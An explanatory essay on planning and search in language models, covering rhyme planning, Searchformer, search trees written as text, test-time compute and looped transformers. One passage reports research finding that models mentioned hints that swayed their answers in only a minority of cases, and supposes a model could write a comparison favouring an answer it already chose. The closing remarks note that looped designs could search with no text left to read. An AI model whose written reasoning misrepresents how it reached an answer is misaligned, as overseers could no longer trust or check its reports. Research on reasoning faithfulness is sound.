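Language models do some planning within a single pass. The best-known case is rhyme, where planning helps because the end of a line restricts how the line can begin. Suppose a poem's first line ends in "fright". A second line that starts "and ran downstairs to find her" is nearly impossible to finish, because hardly any rhyme for "fright" can follow. A writer who has "night" in mind from the start can choose words that lead to it.

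Rhyme also provides the gradual gains required for small changes to the weights to build search. Thinking of the rhyme one word early helps with choosing between "a" and "an", for example, and thinking of it five words early helps more. Thinking ahead helps less when rhymes are plentiful, because a writer who improvises until the last word will often find one that fits.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led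 sensibly to "green", even though the word didn't rhyme. The chosen word affected earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, because the intervention changed the words leading up to the end of the line as well as the last word. It is weaker evidence of search. The model represented two candidates at once and used the second when the first was removed, much like the rival paths in the Sokoban network. But every language model gives some weight to several possible next words, and the model may have favoured "rabbit" simply because it goes with the carrot in the first line. To demonstrate search, an experiment would have to show that the model rated "rabbit" by how well a line could lead to it.

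A later paper, *What's the plan?* (2026), examines how common such planning is. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of the rhyme appears at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The representation it tests for is of a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", so a model could pass the test by maintaining a rhyme constraint through the line without ever considering two particular words.

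*Where's the Plan?* uses a stricter test, which looks for a plan stored at one position. The test inserts activations from a run with a different rhyme and checks whether they strongly steer the line towards that rhyme. A model could plan a rhyme and still fail this test, because it can attend to "fright" again when needed instead of storing a choice in one place. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that model size matters, which would fit a skill that becomes useful only after a model has learned the more common regularities of text.

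These models learned to plan rhymes, although nobody trained them to, by learning to predict poems whose writers had often chosen the rhyme first. This is a small example of a system that learns to plan a little by predicting what people who plan will write.

### Search trees written out as text

Some researchers have taught language models to search in writing by training them on records of searches. In 2024, Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A* search, including the positions the algorithm considered and abandoned. On Sokoban levels it hadn't seen, it found a shortest solution 93.7% of the time. After further training on shorter records it had generated itself, it used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. Another 2024 project, Stream of Search, trained models on written attempts at number puzzles,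 including the mistakes and backtracking.

Schultz and colleagues extended this approach to chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. They started with a transformer of 2.7 billion weights that takes a position as text and outputs a list of moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. The model also works out the position after a move, which moves are legal and whether the game is over. In their external search, ordinary code decided which position to examine next and the model supplied everything else, so the search could run without a separate program that knows the rules.

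In the written version, the model makes those decisions too. It was trained on search trees written out in depth-first order, with positions evaluated by Stockfish and similar programs. The prompt sets the search budget by stating how many moves ahead to look (one to three) and how many moves to try at each position (two to five). Trying two moves at a depth of one adds two positions to the tree, while trying four at a depth of three adds 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. Five moves at a depth of three would add 155, and the researchers left out trees of that size because they didn't fit in the model's context window.

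The model's play improved smoothly as the budget grew. In one example, the move it ranked first without search was wrong, but a search of three moves at a depth of one found the only winning move. This process meets every part of the definition of internal search except that it takes place in text. Because the researchers supplied the algorithm through the training examples, the results are evidence on whether search improves play but provide hardly any on whether training would discover it.

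### When more thinking helps and when it hurts

Most written reasoning is looser than a search tree, and its benefit depends heavily on the question's difficulty. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues sorted competition mathematics problems into five bands by how often a model from Google's PaLM 2 family solved them. They then gave the model extra computation to either revise its answers or generate many partial solutions and keep those that a second network rated highly. This guided search helped most on problems of medium difficulty. It could lower accuracy on easy problems because it found answers that the second network overrated. MuZero had the same problem with its value function. Neither method helped much on the hardest problems.

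Choosing the method to suit the problem's difficulty was about four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best. With the same total computation, the small model could outperform one 14 times its size on problems it already sometimes solved, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length. Reasoning models, which are, showed a similar pattern in 2025. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several on puzzles of adjustable size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well or better when both kinds wrote the same amount of text. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. Critics replied that some of the large puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes 1,023 moves with ten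 discs. It is also a poor test of search, because a short rule gives every move and the solver has no alternatives to compare.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long models reasoned, so it used tasks designed to provoke a decline. In one kind, the model has to count two pieces of fruit, but the question includes irrelevant probabilities. Some models were more likely to be misled by these details the longer they reasoned. Longer reasoning hardly reduced accuracy on tasks where larger models had earlier done worse than small ones, so the two problems seem to have different causes.

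Rethinking an answer can help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose that each extra paragraph of reasoning corrects a wrong answer 10% of the time and spoils a right one 1% of the time. Accuracy then moves towards 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, where the two effects balance. More reasoning therefore greatly improves accuracy on a task that starts at 50%, but reduces it on one that starts at 98%.

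Training can change both rates. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before retraining, its accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. One would expect so little reasoning to be best if most of the difficulty lies in recognising the sounds correctly.

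Mathematics problems usually have one right answer. In planning a delivery route, by contrast, almost any order of stops is valid and the difficulty is finding a short one. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, built a set of such tasks and proved a limit on how often any reasoner can find the best answer:

chance of success ≤ (I + 1)/log₂ N

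N is the effective number of answers that could turn out to be best, and I is the information, in bits, that the reasoner has gathered about which one it is. With about a million possibilities, log₂ N is 20, and a reasoner that has gathered nine bits succeeds at most half the time. With about a trillion, log₂ N is 40, and the same reasoner succeeds at most a quarter of the time. To raise that limit back to half, it needs 19 bits, which it can get by thinking longer or by learning more from each step. A good heuristic increases what the reasoner learns from each step, so the limit doesn't require it to try more candidates as the problem grows.

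### Is written reasoning a search?

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded only for correct and properly formatted answers had learned to write longer reasoning, in which it stopped, re-examined earlier steps and tried other approaches. The model had no search trees to copy, so this result is better evidence than Searchformer that training can produce something like search when the task rewards it.

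It is less certain how much of this came from the reward. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models in the same way on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3).) Qwen, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved far more than Llama, which rarely did. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of checking and backtracking, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. So the reward strengthened a habit that was already there, which Qwen may have picked up from human writing, where people often change their minds.

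Backtracking is not always search. A model that corrects an error and continues is acting as a controller in Demski's sense. It is searching when it develops two approaches far enough to evaluate them and then chooses one. A single chain of thought often contains both, and counting how often the model writes "wait" does not distinguish between them.

Written reasoning that compares alternatives may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model could likewise settle on an answer in its first pass and then write a comparison that favours it.

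A direct test of whether a model uses its written reasoning is to alter the text. If a model has written that one move scores 0.6 and another 0.4, an experimenter can swap the scores and see whether the final choice changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did something similar by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks. The formal results suggest one reason. A model can answer without using its text if the question fits into one pass, but if the question needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the intermediate results have to pass through the text in some form, though not necessarily one a reader would expect.

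### Whether writing replaces search within a pass

Written reasoning reduces the benefit of internal search, just as an external tree search does. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without written reasoning, and a small search within the forward pass would raise this to 75%. If the model can reach 90% by writing 200 tokens of reasoning, and 91% by also searching internally, the internal search adds one percentage point instead of fifteen, so training would only weakly favour it.

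Penalising length restores some of the reason to search within a pass. If every 20 tokens reduce the reward by one point, a model that writes 200 tokens to reach 90% earns 80. A model that searches a little within each pass and reaches 90% with 100 tokens earns 85. Companies pay for every token their models write, so they have a reason to train them to write shorter reasoning. Amiri and colleagues expect the architecture to limit how much the reasoning can be shortened on tasks like the odd-or-even problem, where the working can't shrink much below the length of the question.

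Most of a language model's training happens before it learns to reason in writing. During that stage, it predicts each token of existing text in one pass, without writing notes first, so any look-ahead that improves the prediction has to happen inside the pass. Models probably learn to plan rhymes at this stage.

Other designs, such as the looped transformer, would remove the need to write out intermediate steps. A looped transformer can go through its layers many times before it produces a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work had shown that such a model can do anything a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and strictly more with a logarithmic number of rounds. It also passes its full activations from one round to the next, instead of the 17 or so bits that a token carries. Such a model could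 carry out long searches without leaving any text to read.
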